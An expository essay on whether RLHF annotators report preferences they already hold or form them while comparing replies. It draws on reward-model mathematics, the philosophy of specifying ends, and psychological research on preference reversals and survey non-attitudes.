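# When human feedback forms preferences instead of reporting them

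## How comparisons train a reward model, and what is assumed about the person judging

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems using people's judgments of the systems' outputs. In its most common form, a person reads two replies to the same request and picks the better one. Developers collect many thousands of these choices, train a second model to predict them, and use its predictions to guide the training of the original system. People who compare or rate AI outputs so that developers can train or evaluate a model are called annotators.

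Most work on RLHF treats each choice as a report of a preference the annotator already had. But an annotator may start with only a loose aim, such as "be helpful," and work out what it means only on seeing the two replies. The data would then include decisions that annotators first made while comparing replies.

### From a choice to a score

A language model that has only been pre-trained to predict text tends to reproduce the patterns in its training text, including harmful ones. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides the remedy into four steps. First, annotators rank outputs by some criterion. Second, where several people have judged the same outputs, the developers combine the rankings, for instance by majority. Third, they use the result to build a reward model, which can score any output. Fourth, they adjust the language model by reinforcement learning to make high-scoring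 outputs more likely.

An annotator is given a prompt, two replies, and instructions that name a criterion such as helpfulness. How she answers depends on the interface. Lambert's *Lecture 8*, part of a course on RLHF, describes several designs. Anthropic's early research interface had an eight-point scale with no midpoint, so annotators had to favor one reply, while the public comparison site Chatbot Arena let people declare a tie. Some products collect only a thumbs up or a thumbs down. For training, though, almost everyone works from pairs and reduces the answer to two labels, "chosen" and "rejected".

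To get from labels to scores, developers have traditionally used a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each reply has a score, written r, and the probability of a choice depends on the gap between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

If the scores are equal, the formula predicts that annotators will choose A 50% of the time. This rises to about 73% if A leads by one point, 88% for two points, and 95% for three.

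The reward model is usually a language model that developers have altered to output a single number. Its scores start out roughly arbitrary. For each pair in the data, the training program converts the gap between the model's two scores into a probability for the choice the annotator made. The penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability. Suppose reply A scores two points higher than reply B. The penalty is about 0.13 if the annotator chose A and about 2.13 if she chose B, in which case the program adjusts the model so that B's score rises relative to A's. After many thousands of pairs, the model has learned which features of a reply are associated with being chosen, and it can score replies that no annotator has seen.

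Those scores have no absolute meaning, so a score of 7 does not measure how good a reply is. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of the theory of deep learning, explains that training supervises only the differences between scores, because adding the same amount to the score of every reply to a given prompt leaves all the predicted probabilities unchanged. The sensible checks on a reward model are whether it predicts comparisons kept out of its training, whether its predicted probabilities match the observed frequencies, and how a system behaves after training on its scores.

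Developers can use the scores for reinforcement learning, in which the language model writes replies, the reward model scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring ones more probable. They can instead generate several replies to a prompt and keep the one with the best score. A related method, direct preference optimization, skips the separate reward model and adjusts the language model directly on the chosen and rejected replies. It needs the same human choices, and Coyne holds that almost all of his analysis of annotators also applies to it.

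### Where developers still use human comparisons

Human choices are no longer the only source of training signal, and for many skills they are not the main one. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes two substitutes. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, another model replaces the human annotator, sometimes guided by written principles, because human annotation is hard to scale up. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, a program checks the output by comparing a mathematical answer with the known solution or by running the code. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning that used only checks of this kind. Every prompt in the data had an unambiguous programmatic test, so training did not need a reward model, whose noise might have overwhelmed the signal.

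No program can run such a test on a letter of condolence, so developers still use human comparisons for conversation. NVIDIA, which publishes its training recipes in unusual detail, describes how it combined the two approaches in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026). The main stage of reinforcement learning covered 21 environments, including mathematics, code, safety and chat, mostly with verifiable rewards. A separate RLHF stage at the end was meant to improve instruction following and the overall quality of interaction. For its reward model, NVIDIA used two existing collections of human preferences and some that it had gathered more recently. In the successor, *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), the reward model again compares two candidate replies. It applies written principles if the developers supply them, and otherwise judges by general helpfulness and quality. NVIDIA also used a reward model to pick the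 best of several candidate replies when it assembled example conversations.

Unlike traditional Bradley-Terry models, these reward models are generative, meaning they reason in text before giving a verdict. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) cites several studies in which generative reward models generalized better. Training still relies on human choices, because the model is rewarded for matching the recorded rankings and helpfulness scores. NVIDIA's formula labels these records "ground truth", meaning data that developers treat as the correct answer. The change in architecture doesn't settle whether annotators were reporting preferences they already had or forming them as they chose.

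Other laboratories publish less. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists "preference selection" first among the tasks crowd workers do to help improve its models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists human-preference data among the data used in post-training.

### What the formula takes for granted

One simple interpretation of the Bradley-Terry formula assumes that each reply has a definite value to the annotator. She estimates both values with some error, because her attention slips or the text is long, and picks the reply that seems more valuable. If the errors are independent and follow the same Gumbel distribution, a roughly bell-shaped curve, the formula gives the exact probability that she picks A. Her choice is then a noisy measurement of a difference in value that existed before she compared the replies.

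In the standard version, the score depends only on the prompt and the reply. There is no term for who the judge is, what she judged a minute earlier, which reply was on the left, or how the instructions worded the question. If one of these affects her answer, the fitted model treats the effect as error. But if the effect correlates with some feature of the replies, such as their length, it ends up in the score.

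Anyone who reads the scores as people's preferences must assume procedure invariance, decision psychologists' term for the idea that equivalent ways of asking reveal the same preference. Swapping the two replies on the screen should not change which one the annotator prefers. Nor should it matter whether the annotator picks the better reply or rates each one separately and lets the developer compare the ratings. Developers rely heavily on this assumption because they want the reward model to remain valid outside the annotation task, for users who never saw the instructions.

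Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on whether RLHF data contain genuine preferences, set out a wider chain of assumptions that the annotator has a preference about the replies, that the task captures it, and that combining annotators' answers when they disagree recovers the true signal. Critics concerned about differences in values have mostly challenged the third assumption. The first two concern each annotator individually, and they hold only if she understands the criterion as others do, has views that last, and works with an interface that does not distort them. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many comparisons meet these conditions closely enough, especially when one reply is plainly better.

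Lambert is harsher. The usual justification for putting preferences on a single numerical scale is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1947. It assumes that preferences satisfy a handful of axioms, and Lambert thinks essentially none of them hold in RLHF. Preferences drift during and after labelling, depend on context and framing, and can be circular in complex cases. The most important axiom here is completeness, which requires a person to prefer one of any two options or be indifferent between them, and someone who has not yet worked out what she is looking for does neither.

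A developer can use the formula without making any claim about what goes on in people's heads. The probability then just summarizes how often they choose A. Ghafouri and colleagues accept much of this view. If an annotator chooses A in 75% of contexts, they consider that a measurable weak preference and say that training on it can be defensible. But they object that even accurate frequencies can include choices by people who had no preference to begin with, and choices that follow surface wording or the order of presentation, which a model should not learn.

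Developers could in principle tell annotators what counts as helpful, but instructions cannot foresee every case, and the developers' own aims may still be changing. For InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, OpenAI wrote pages of guidance on ranking replies as helpful, truthful and harmless. Lambert reports that in a typical contract for human data, worth about $500,000, the buyer throws out much of the first batches while narrowing its goals and methods. The wording of the question matters too. In Coyne's analysis, developers who ask "Which best fits company policy?" are telling annotators to apply somebody else's standard. If developers ask only which output annotators prefer, annotators can take that as an invitation to decide for themselves.

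### A request from someone whose parent has died

Suppose a user writes that a parent has died and asks what to do now. Reply A offers sympathy, assures the user that very little has to happen today, and suggests calling a friend. Reply B lists practical steps: get the death certified, phone a funeral director, tell the employer, and find out whether there is a will. Both replies are accurate and neither is cold. The annotator must mark the more helpful one, but she has never decided what help means for someone in that position.

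Being helpful is her end, in the philosopher's sense of something a person aims at or values. She may value it for its own sake, as a final end, if she cares about the user, but it is a means if she only wants to be paid. Either way, it is an undecided end as long as its content does not determine which of the two replies serves it better. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Reply A does well on emotional support, while reply B does well on being informative and actionable.

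She picks B. There are at least four things she might have been doing.

She may have been reporting a settled view, since people can hold one without ever having put it into words. Perhaps she has always helped bereaved friends by making lists and phone calls, and would have picked B last month as readily as today. In that case, she "never decided" only because she never needed to deliberate. A developer can still misread a settled view. An annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "actionable" will give very consistent answers, and her disagreement with a colleague who takes it to mean "supportive" may be more about the word than about the replies.

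Or she may have settled the matter while answering. Before she saw the pair, nothing in what she wanted favoured either reply. As she reads them, she notices that the user asked what to *do*, and she concludes that helping a newly bereaved person who asks that question means setting out the next few tasks in order. Philosophers call this specification, which means making a goal more definite by settling what would count as achieving it in a particular kind of case. She now has a standard she lacked before, and she would give it as her reason for choosing B.

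The way she was asked may also have produced her answer. B's numbered list may have looked more thorough beside a paragraph of prose, or the previous ten items may all have been requests for instructions. Her choice is an artifact of the query if it came from wording, order, format or setting and she would not endorse that influence as a reason. For example, if she learned that she had chosen B because it was on the right, she would be unlikely to say that its position made it more helpful.

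Finally, she may have had no view and formed none, and clicked only because the form required a choice. Survey researchers call such an answer a non-attitude, and Ghafouri and colleagues note that people give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. When they sort annotators' answers, they tie the term to items that offer no plausible basis for a preference, such as a routine greeting. By that test, a message about a death should seldom produce a non-attitude. But an annotator who is three hundred items into her day can have no view even on an item that offers plenty to care about.

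The training data records all of this as one line containing the prompt, B as the chosen response and A as the rejected one. The fitting procedure raises B's score relative to A's by the same amount whichever account is true. Her explanation, her judgment of the same pair in the opposite order, or a second judgment a month later might help distinguish the cases, but the label includes none of these.

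The usual psychological vocabulary does not separate specifications from artifacts either. A constructed preference is one that a person puts together while answering, from whatever considerations are salient at the time, and this describes both. Framing, the wording or setting that makes one consideration more salient than another, can contribute to both. If the instructions give "clear next steps" as an example of helpfulness, they draw the annotator's attention to the user's practical needs. She may decide that meeting those needs is what help means after a death, and stand by it, or she may forget the idea as soon as the instructions change. Ghafouri and colleagues instead class measurement artifacts separately, as failures of the instrument, and describe constructed preferences as a weak signal that is unstable across contexts. Whether a standard that someone has just worked out for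 herself is that unstable is an empirical question.

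## Theory: how a judgment about a case can settle an open end

Suppose the annotator decides, while reading the two replies, that helping a newly bereaved person means setting out the next few tasks. She would say she had a reason for this. But many philosophers have held that nobody can reach such a conclusion by reasoning, because people reason only about how to get what they already want.

### Deliberating about means

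Fehige's *Instrumentalism* (2001) defines the doctrine as the claim that people can be more or less rational in choosing means to their ends, but not in having the ends. David Hume gave it its best-known slogan, that reason is the slave of the passions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason* connects the doctrine's appeal to many philosophers' doubt that a scientific picture of the world has room for values that hold whatever anyone wants. Criticizing someone's ends would apparently require such values. A follower of Hume can still criticize one end by pointing to another. If someone cares more about professional success than about leisure, she has grounds for taking less leisure when the two conflict. But the criticism always starts from ends she already has.

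For an instrumentalist, the annotator faces a factual question about which reply will bring about more help. A researcher could offer to find out by following up with a thousand bereaved users, half of whom received one reply and half the other. The researcher would have to ask what to measure, because there is no effect to look for until someone chooses an outcome. It could be how distressed the users felt that evening, how many registered the death on time, or how many felt that somebody had listened.

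Millgram (2008), in *Specificationism*, gives another example. In the 1970s and 1980s, French government bodies and the contractor Matra Transport spent about half a billion francs on Aramis, a transit system in which a passenger would sit down, enter a destination and ride there without changing or stopping on the way. A commuter stuck in traffic might well say "build it," but Millgram asks what there was to build. The description was too thin for anyone to ask a supplier to bid on a part, so somebody first had to finish deciding what the system was.

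Aristotle wrote that a doctor does not deliberate about whether to heal, nor an orator about whether to convince. People often read him as saying that we deliberate only about means, but most recent scholars think he meant something weaker, according to *Aristotle's Denial of Deliberation about Ends* (Cammack 2013). The Greek phrase translated as "means" is closer to "things toward the end," and deciding what counts as the end could be one of those things. A doctor who takes healing for granted may still have to work out what healing would mean for a 90-year-old patient with three illnesses.

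Aurel Kolnai's "Deliberation is of Ends" (1961–62) argues against the traditional view. Cammack lists him among those who think Aristotle's remark applies only to the deliberation in hand. On this reading, someone working out how to reach a goal has to hold that goal fixed for the moment, but may have deliberated about it earlier. She also cites him for the much stronger idea that we only ever choose ends.

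### Constitutive means

The reply to instrumentalism depends on a distinction that Wiggins (1980) drew in *Deliberation and Practical Reason* between two kinds of thing that are "toward" an end. Some cause the end, as a cloak keeps out the cold or a drug relieves pain, and we can say what the end is without mentioning them. Others, called constituents of the end or constitutive means, count in themselves as achieving it, partly or wholly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason and the Structure of Actions* draws a similar distinction between buying watercress, which is a means to making a salad, and chopping the nuts, which is part of making it.

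Both kinds turn up in the two replies to the bereaved user. A funeral director's phone number helps to bring about a funeral. A sentence of sympathy may also have an effect, such as a calmer evening, but acknowledging the death may be part of helping someone whose parent has died, whatever it does to their mood. Two annotators could agree about every effect of both replies and still disagree about whether acknowledging the death is part of helping. When one of them decides, she settles something about the end, although her task looked like a choice between two instruments.

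Does she discover what help consists of, or decide it? On Wiggins's reading, Aristotle treats specifying an end as an intellectual problem that a person can get right or wrong. We wish for something because we think it good, not the other way around. Cammack objects that scholars who count specification as deliberation erase Aristotle's constant distinction between ends and what contributes to them. He preferred verbs such as "search for" and "define" for inquiry into what an end is, and kept "deliberate" for matters within a person's power. On Cammack's reading, human ends come from nature and are not in anyone's power.

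This is mostly a dispute about Aristotle, since Cammack accepts that people can reason about what an end involves. But it matters for labels, because two annotators who disagree about the same case may both have judged well if annotators partly decide what help is. If they discover it instead, the two cannot both be right, and even a thoughtful, sincere label can be wrong.

### What makes one end a specification of another

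Henry Richardson, a philosopher at Georgetown University, worked the idea out in most detail. In *Specifying ends*, a chapter of his book *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends*, Richardson (1994) treats specification as a relation between two ends or norms. He distinguishes it from deducing what to do from a rule and from finding a means. He starts by observing that our ends and norms need not be "absolute," in the sense of covering every possible act without exception. The norm "Help people who write for advice," for example, holds for the most part, which leaves room to say more exactly what it requires.

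A 1990 article on specifying norms set out four conditions. In this case, the original norm is "help people who write for advice," and the candidate specification is the annotator's "when someone newly bereaved asks what to do, help by setting out the next few tasks in order."

The two must have the same normative status. A requirement can become a more detailed requirement, but not a permission. Here both are aims, so the candidate meets this condition.

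The candidate may be narrower than the original, but anything that satisfies the candidate must also satisfy the original, when we read both strictly and ignore the "for the most part." So setting out tasks for a bereaved person who asks must always be a way of helping someone who has written for advice.

The narrowing must also add something about what to do, when, where, how, why, by whom or for whom. Weakening "always" to "sometimes" is not enough. The annotator has specified whom to help (newly bereaved people who ask what to do) and how (with tasks, in order).

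Finally, whatever she adds must be relevant to the original. "Help by choosing the reply on the right" is definite, but a reply's position on the screen has no bearing on whether it helps. Of the four conditions, this one does the most to distinguish specifications from artifacts of the query.

The four conditions define a specification but don't determine which one to adopt. "When someone newly bereaved asks what to do, help by offering sympathy and leaving the tasks for tomorrow" meets them just as well. Richardson had addressed this problem of arbitrariness in his doctoral dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends* (1986). He argued that a person should specify an end in the way that makes all her ends fit together best, and that a trained perception of the situation helps her notice which of them are at stake.

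Suppose the annotator also wants users to stay in charge of their affairs, and dislikes replies that make people feel managed. A list of tasks helps users stay in charge but may make them feel managed, so she mentally shortens it to the two or three things that cannot wait. Then she remembers that when her own father died, a friend's list was the only useful thing anyone sent. She is surer of that than of any general principle about grief. Richardson thinks people are often surer of a concrete judgment than of a general one, and that the concrete judgment can properly correct the general one.

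*Moral Reasoning*, Richardson's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes the procedure, in John Rawls's phrase, as working "from both ends." People revise particular judgments in the light of principles and principles in the light of particular judgments, and they "prune and adjust" until all of them fit together. Richardson rejects the view of Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian utilitarian, that a person can rationally resolve a conflict between two considerations only by appealing to a third that is more general and better supported than either. The deliberator may even revise her idea of what coherence requires.

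He wanted an alternative to weighing considerations by feel. *Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification* (Furlan, 2024) quotes a remark that intuitive balancing suffers from "arbitrariness and lack of rational grounding." If an annotator says only that practicality outweighs sympathy here, that gives neither her nor anyone else much idea of what to expect in the next case.

### Has she changed the subject, made an excuse, or had too free a hand?

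Perhaps the annotator has replaced her end with a different one. In *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends*, a review of Richardson's book, Garver mentions someone who wants to be a doctor but, on learning more about medicine, finds law school more and more appealing. That person has dropped an end. Garver contrasts this with someone who first wants national security and then comes to desire courageous deeds for their own sake. This second person has narrowed an end to what he can achieve himself.

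The would-be doctor fails Richardson's conditions, because practicing law is not a way of practicing medicine. So would an annotator who set out to help the user and ended up choosing whatever would please her supervisor. Paulo (2016), in *Specifying Specification*, presents the whole method as a way to keep a stable connection between someone's starting points and later conclusions.

This reply is weakest where the end is most open. To check that listing tasks is always a way of helping, the annotator needs to know what counts as helping, which is what she was trying to settle. Clear cases rule out many candidates, since nobody thinks it helps a grieving person to get the legal deadlines wrong. But they don't settle the choice between sympathy and practical steps, where there may be no sharp line between refining an end and slightly changing it. That difference matters less to someone interpreting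 the label than to a philosopher, because either way the annotator chose by a standard she did not have before she read the pair.

A follower of Hume will suspect instead that the annotator liked reply B first, perhaps because she has always found condolences embarrassing, and then came up with her thought about what help requires as an excuse. Fehige's own theory of caring suggests a subtler version of this suspicion. He proposes that something is dear to a person if she would be pleased on fully representing it to herself, at least when she is calm, sober and undisturbed. That can be true of someone who has never thought about it. An annotator who reads B and likes it may just have discovered what she already cared about, in which case her label reports an existing preference.

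Some apparent specifications surely are discoveries of this kind, though nobody can tell by reflection alone how many. But on Fehige's theory, she had a prior preference only if there is a definite fact about how she would react. Suppose she would warm to B after picturing the paperwork, and to A after picturing the first night alone in the house. Then she may have had no single attitude for the choice to reveal. Reasoning about an end also differs from making excuses, because it can lead to a conclusion the reasoner dislikes. If the annotator's other ends had supported condolences, she would have had to accept them despite disliking them. Someone who is only making excuses never reaches an unwelcome conclusion. An investigator can look for such conclusions, although this difference doesn't show that annotators usually reason well.

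A harder objection to answer is that coherence permits too much. A second annotator, with much the same general ends, decides that help after a death means company first and logistics later. Her decision also fits everything else she cares about. Richardson criticized intuitive balancing as arbitrary, and his own standard seems open to the same criticism. *Practical Reasoning Through Coherent Goal Specification* (2001), a Vanderbilt University dissertation, adds that even a minor change in circumstances can radically change which set of goals is most coherent, so a person who followed coherence alone might never stop revising their goals. It proposes building some stability over time into the standard.

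Richardson can answer that a rational choice need not be the only rational choice. Coherence still rules out many specifications, and where several remain, it is the "sovereign deliberator who declares closure," in a line that Garver quotes from the book. This answer is reasonable for someone deciding how to live, but it gives no reason to expect careful annotators to converge. Furlan defends the thesis that no finite list can capture all the exceptions to a moral principle. If that is right, any standard the annotators settle on will eventually meet a case it does not cover.

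### Options on a par

Ruth Chang's *Hard Choices* considers cases where a person's reasons favor neither option. One option is better in some relevant respects, the other is better in others, and neither seems at least as good as the other overall. Chang argues that such a choice can be hard even without ignorance, which most people blame for the difficulty. In her example, you taste a lemon sorbet and a slice of apple pie, and neither tastes better to you. You aren't missing any information, because you are the authority on how things taste to you right now.

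Perhaps the pie and the sorbet are equally good. You can test this by adding whipped cream to the pie. The pie now tastes better than before, but you may still find that it doesn't taste better than the sorbet. If the plain pie and the sorbet were equally good, any improvement to the pie would make it better than the sorbet. In that case, the plain pie is neither better than the sorbet, nor worse, nor equally good.

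Many philosophers conclude from arguments like this that the options cannot be compared. Chang thinks they can compare in a fourth way, which she calls being on a par. When one option is better, the difference between them favors it, and when they are equal, the difference is zero. When they are on a par, there is a real difference, but it favors neither. This tends to happen when two things are very different in kind but roughly similar in overall value, as two careers can be.

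The two replies to the bereaved user could be on a par as well. Adding a useful phone number to B would improve it without necessarily making it better than A. The Bradley-Terry formula cannot represent this because it scores both replies on a single scale, where any improvement breaks a tie. If A and B have equal scores and the phone number raises B's by 0.1, the predicted probability of choosing B rises from 50% to 52.5%.

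According to Chang, a person whose options are on a par can commit to a feature of one of them. By putting herself behind that feature, she makes it a reason for her that she did not have before. Someone torn between law and philosophy can commit to the financial security of law, and may then have most reason to become a lawyer. She can also drift, as Chang says many law students do, by intentionally choosing law because it is the path of least resistance or will please her parents, without standing behind any feature of it. Chang counts drifting as rational too, since it doesn't go against the reasons the person had to begin with.

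Picking, by contrast, means selecting arbitrarily between equally good options, as when a shopper takes one of two identical tins.

The claim that people can create reasons by an act of will is controversial. Philosophers widely reject bootstrapping, in which someone acquires a reason to act just by adopting an end that she had no reason to adopt. Chang guards against this by limiting the power to cases where the reasons that come from the options themselves are on a par, so nobody can create a reason to maim people by committing to it. Skeptics may still say that a commitment strengthens a person's resolve without giving her a new reason.

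Chang does not think that hard choices arise from indeterminacy, so her account is less close to Richardson's than it first appears. She argues that if it were indeterminate what you should do, you could rationally settle the matter any way you liked, and the choice would not be hard. Richardson would disagree, because a person's other ends can make one way of settling it better than another. The annotator with an undecided end is unclear about what helping requires, whereas in a hard choice of Chang's kind, she might see exactly what is good about each reply and still find that neither is better overall. The two accounts can apply in sequence. The annotator first specifies her end as far as her other ends allow, and where two specifications fit about equally well, she commits or drifts.

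| How she arrives at B | What was open beforehand | What leads her to B | What carries over to later cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | What helping requires in this kind of case | A view of what it requires, supported by her other ends | The standard, until she has a reason to revise it |
| Commitment | Which of two replies on a par to favor | She puts herself behind practicality | A reason to favor practicality, for as long as she stays committed |
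| Drifting | Which of two replies on a par to favor | Convenience, habit or some other influence she does not stand behind | Perhaps the habit |
| Picking | Which of two equally good replies to take | Nothing about the replies | Nothing |

### Telling a specification from an artifact

Kolnai, Wiggins and Richardson were not writing about people who label AI outputs. Chang developed her account for choices such as careers and desserts, though she has since applied it to AI design, as Cheng reports in *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*. The following tests for whether an annotator has specified her end on the spot are therefore inferred from this literature.

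1. She takes her choice to answer the question of what the end requires in this kind of case.
2. Her answer fits her other ends.
3. She endorses it on reflection, including after she learns how the question may have influenced her.
4. It guides her in later cases, unless she revises it for a reason.

The first test is to ask the annotator why she chose B. She passes if she answers that the user asked what to do, and that helping someone in that position means telling them what comes next. "They were both fine" suggests picking or drifting. "It seemed more thorough" is ambiguous, because she may think a bereaved person needs thoroughness, or a numbered list may just have made B look thorough.

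One way to test for fit is to remind her that yesterday she marked down a reply to a user with a new cancer diagnosis because it went straight to logistics. She may be able to explain that the cases differ because that user had described being frightened and had not asked what to do. If she can't explain the difference, she should revise one of the two judgments. If she doesn't care which one, she probably wasn't settling anything.

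The third test swaps the formats, so that A's sympathy comes as a list and B's tasks as a paragraph. An annotator who now prefers A was responding to the list, and she is unlikely to defend that as a view about grief. But she need not reject every influence. If the phrase "clear next steps" in the instructions made her think of the user's practical needs, she can reasonably be glad it did, because she might have overlooked them.

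Later cases show whether she has a standard at all. A man writes that his wife died in March and he can't stop crying. The annotator prefers a sympathetic reply, which is consistent with her standard, since he has not asked what to do. Then a woman writes, "My brother was killed last night. What do I do now?" By her standard the annotator should prefer the list, but she chooses sympathy again. When asked why, she says that the woman is in shock and that "what do I do" is not always a question about arrangements. She has revised her standard for a reason and made it more specific. If she had no reason to give, that would have been some evidence that no standard was guiding her the first time either. *Specification and other methods for determining morally relevant facts*, a paper on medical ethics, finds strong similarities between specification and reasoning from case to case, and the annotator's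 standard works a little like a precedent.

A fluent annotator can make up a standard after the fact and pass the first test, and perhaps the third. The second and fourth are harder to pass this way because they commit her to verdicts on other cases. But someone who reports a view she had already settled may also pass all four, because she too has a standard that fits her other ends and guides her. To distinguish her from someone who settled the matter while answering, an investigator needs evidence about the time before the question. Earlier judgments would help, as would evidence that an equally fair presentation of the same pair would have led the annotator to a different standard, which she would have endorsed just as readily.

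### Why a stable answer is not enough, and not required

Showing the annotator the same pair a month later would be a simpler test, and a developer might prefer it, but it wouldn't establish that she had specified anything. She could choose B again out of habit. If she favors numbered lists because they look thorough, she may well favor them next month too.

Conversely, someone who did specify her end may give a different answer later. She may have reconsidered after meeting the woman whose brother was killed. She may have forgotten the standard that was her reason at the time. Or two specifications may fit her other ends equally well, so that she settles on the other one when she starts afresh. In Chang's account, a person can undo a commitment "even in the next moment" if she finds that she can no longer put herself behind it, but she still had the reason while the commitment lasted.

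Stability still counts as evidence. A standard that shifted with every small change in the surroundings, a worry raised in the Vanderbilt dissertation, would guide nobody and fail the fourth test. So laboratory experiments on whether newly formed preferences last are relevant. But to interpret a reversal, an investigator has to find out why it happened, because an annotator who has thought of a better reason can produce the same pair of labels as one who has merely seen the replies in the opposite order.

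## Laboratory psychology: how questions shape preferences and whether the result lasts

Since the late 1960s, psychologists have been testing whether people already have preferences when they are asked a question or form them while answering. The participants have mostly been students choosing between gambles, household goods, imaginary jobs or unpleasant noises, which is very different from deciding how to help a bereaved stranger. But the researchers often asked the same person about the same options in two different ways, and some checked later whether the answers had lasted.

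### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Suppose someone offers you two bets. The safe bet gives you a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The long shot gives you a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Their average payoffs are almost identical, at $3.95 and $3.94. Which would you rather play? If you owned both bets, what is the lowest price you would accept for each?

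If both questions tap the same preference, anyone who would rather play the safe bet should also want more money for it. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, put such questions to 173 male undergraduates. The students first chose between the bets in each pair, and about an hour later they named a selling price for every bet on its own. No real money was at stake. Their answers on six pairs, including the one above, came out like this:

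| | Asked more for the safe bet | Asked more for the long shot |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the safe bet | 8.5% | 42.5% |
| Chose the long shot | 3.1% | 45.9% |

When students chose the safe bet, they asked a higher price for the long shot 83% of the time, but when they chose the long shot, they asked a higher price for the safe bet only 6% of the time. Of the 173 students, 127 priced the long shot higher every time they had chosen the safe bet.

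Carelessness doesn't explain this. Lichtenstein and Slovic worked out what would happen if each student had a single true preference and sometimes reported it wrongly. At its closest fit to the data, this model predicted equal numbers of reversals in both directions, but the actual figures were 42.5% and 3.1%. The students weren't indifferent either. Their preferences averaged 2.94 on a scale from 1 ("slight") to 4 ("very strong"), and were just as strong for the choices they later contradicted as for the others.

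In a smaller experiment, 14 men played the bets on a roulette wheel for winnings of up to $8. They answered every question three times. Before each final answer, the experimenter reminded them of their first two answers and invited them to reconsider. Six still reversed at every opportunity, and five did so some of the time.

Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that the response format changes how much weight people give to each attribute. A price is an amount of money, so someone who has to name one starts from the amount she could win and works downward to allow for the odds and the possible loss. She tends to adjust too little. This hardly affects her price for the safe bet, because a 99% chance of $4 needs very little discount, but it greatly inflates her price for the long shot. In the first experiment, students priced the long shots at an average of $3.56 above their expected value.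 People choosing between two bets have no such starting point, since they can compare the bets attribute by attribute.

A third experiment, with 49 pairs of bets, supports this account. When the long shot carried the larger possible loss, students chose the safe bet 73% of the time, and when it carried the smaller loss they did so only 34% of the time. The possible losses had no such effect on their prices. The sizes of the prizes worked the other way around. The more the long shot's prize exceeded the safe bet's, the more students priced the long shot higher, but this made no difference to how many chose it. (These students named buying prices, which run lower than selling prices, and they reversed less often.)

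*The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995), a review in *American Psychologist*, covers two decades of follow-up research. One team replaced the cash prizes with non-cash ones, such as a dinner for two or a week's cinema pass. Reversals fell from 41% to 24%, as expected if people overweight cash prizes because their answer is also in cash. Another team tracked what participants looked at on a computer screen. Those who reversed spent a larger share of their time on the payoffs when pricing than when choosing.

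The effect also appears outside gambling. In one problem, people compared two road-safety programs, one of which saved more lives but at a higher cost per life. When asked to choose, 67% took the program that saved more lives. Other participants saw the same problem with one number missing and filled it in to make the programs equally attractive. Their answers imply that only 4% of them would have chosen the program that saved more lives. When choosing, people seem to rely on whichever attribute they consider most important, perhaps because that is easier to justify.

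In 1979, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott ran experiments with the declared aim of discrediting the psychologists' work as applied to economics. They listed thirteen objections, including that participants might behave oddly when the experimenters are psychologists. They paid people for good decisions, let them say they were indifferent, and had economists run the sessions, but the reversals persisted. Lichtenstein and Slovic's *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (1973) had already reported reversals among patrons of a Las Vegas casino. For one pair of bets, 87% of those who chose the safe bet put a higher price on the long shot.

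Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman tested whether people have the same preferences in both tasks but those preferences are circular, which would preserve procedure invariance. They added a fixed sum of cash that participants compared with each bet. Only 10% of the reversals were circular. In the other 90%, the price a person named for a bet did not match her choice between that bet and the cash, and most often she had priced the long shot too high.

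### What "constructed" means

Slovic concluded from results like these that people often construct their preferences on the spot rather than read them off a "master list", especially when the options are complex or unfamiliar. They may start from a convenient number and adjust it, go by the most important attribute, or ignore whatever the options have in common. The format, wording and time available affect which of these they do, so two equivalent questions can lead to different answers, and there may be no fact about which answer is the real preference.

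Economists treat a decision as an attempt to maximize something. The psychologist David Krantz, whom Slovic quotes, went further and suggested that there may be nothing to maximize, because people have many goals that don't share a common measure. On that view, people making decisions are solving problems, and they should be. Slovic's review comes closest here to Richardson's idea of specifying an end, but most of it concerns how people trade one known attribute against another, which they can do without asking what they ultimately want.

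The word "constructed" is also used for more than one claim. *Values and preferences*, a review article about its definition, points out that it can mean only that a preference changes with context, and argues that all preferences are constructed in that sense. The claim that matters for annotation is the narrower one that the person had no preference between these options until somebody asked.

### Survey answers from people with no opinion, or with several

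Political scientists had found the same problem in opinion polls. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), Philip Converse examined how a panel of Americans answered the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Many people changed sides between interviews. If they had been gradually changing their minds, their answers should have differed more over four years than over two. On one question, about whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business, the difference was hardly larger over four years. Converse concluded that a minority held a steady opinion and the rest answered as if at random. He later called such answers non-attitudes.

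Critics found this too harsh. Christopher Achen argued in 1975 that vague questions can produce the same instability among people who do have attitudes. John Zaller offered a different account in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). According to Zaller, people have conflicting considerations on most issues, and they answer an interviewer based on the ones that happen to come to mind. The wording of the question, the question before it or the morning's news can affect which ones do. Someone might support a welfare program in May, when she is thinking of a cousin who lost his job, and oppose it in June, when she is thinking about her tax bill.

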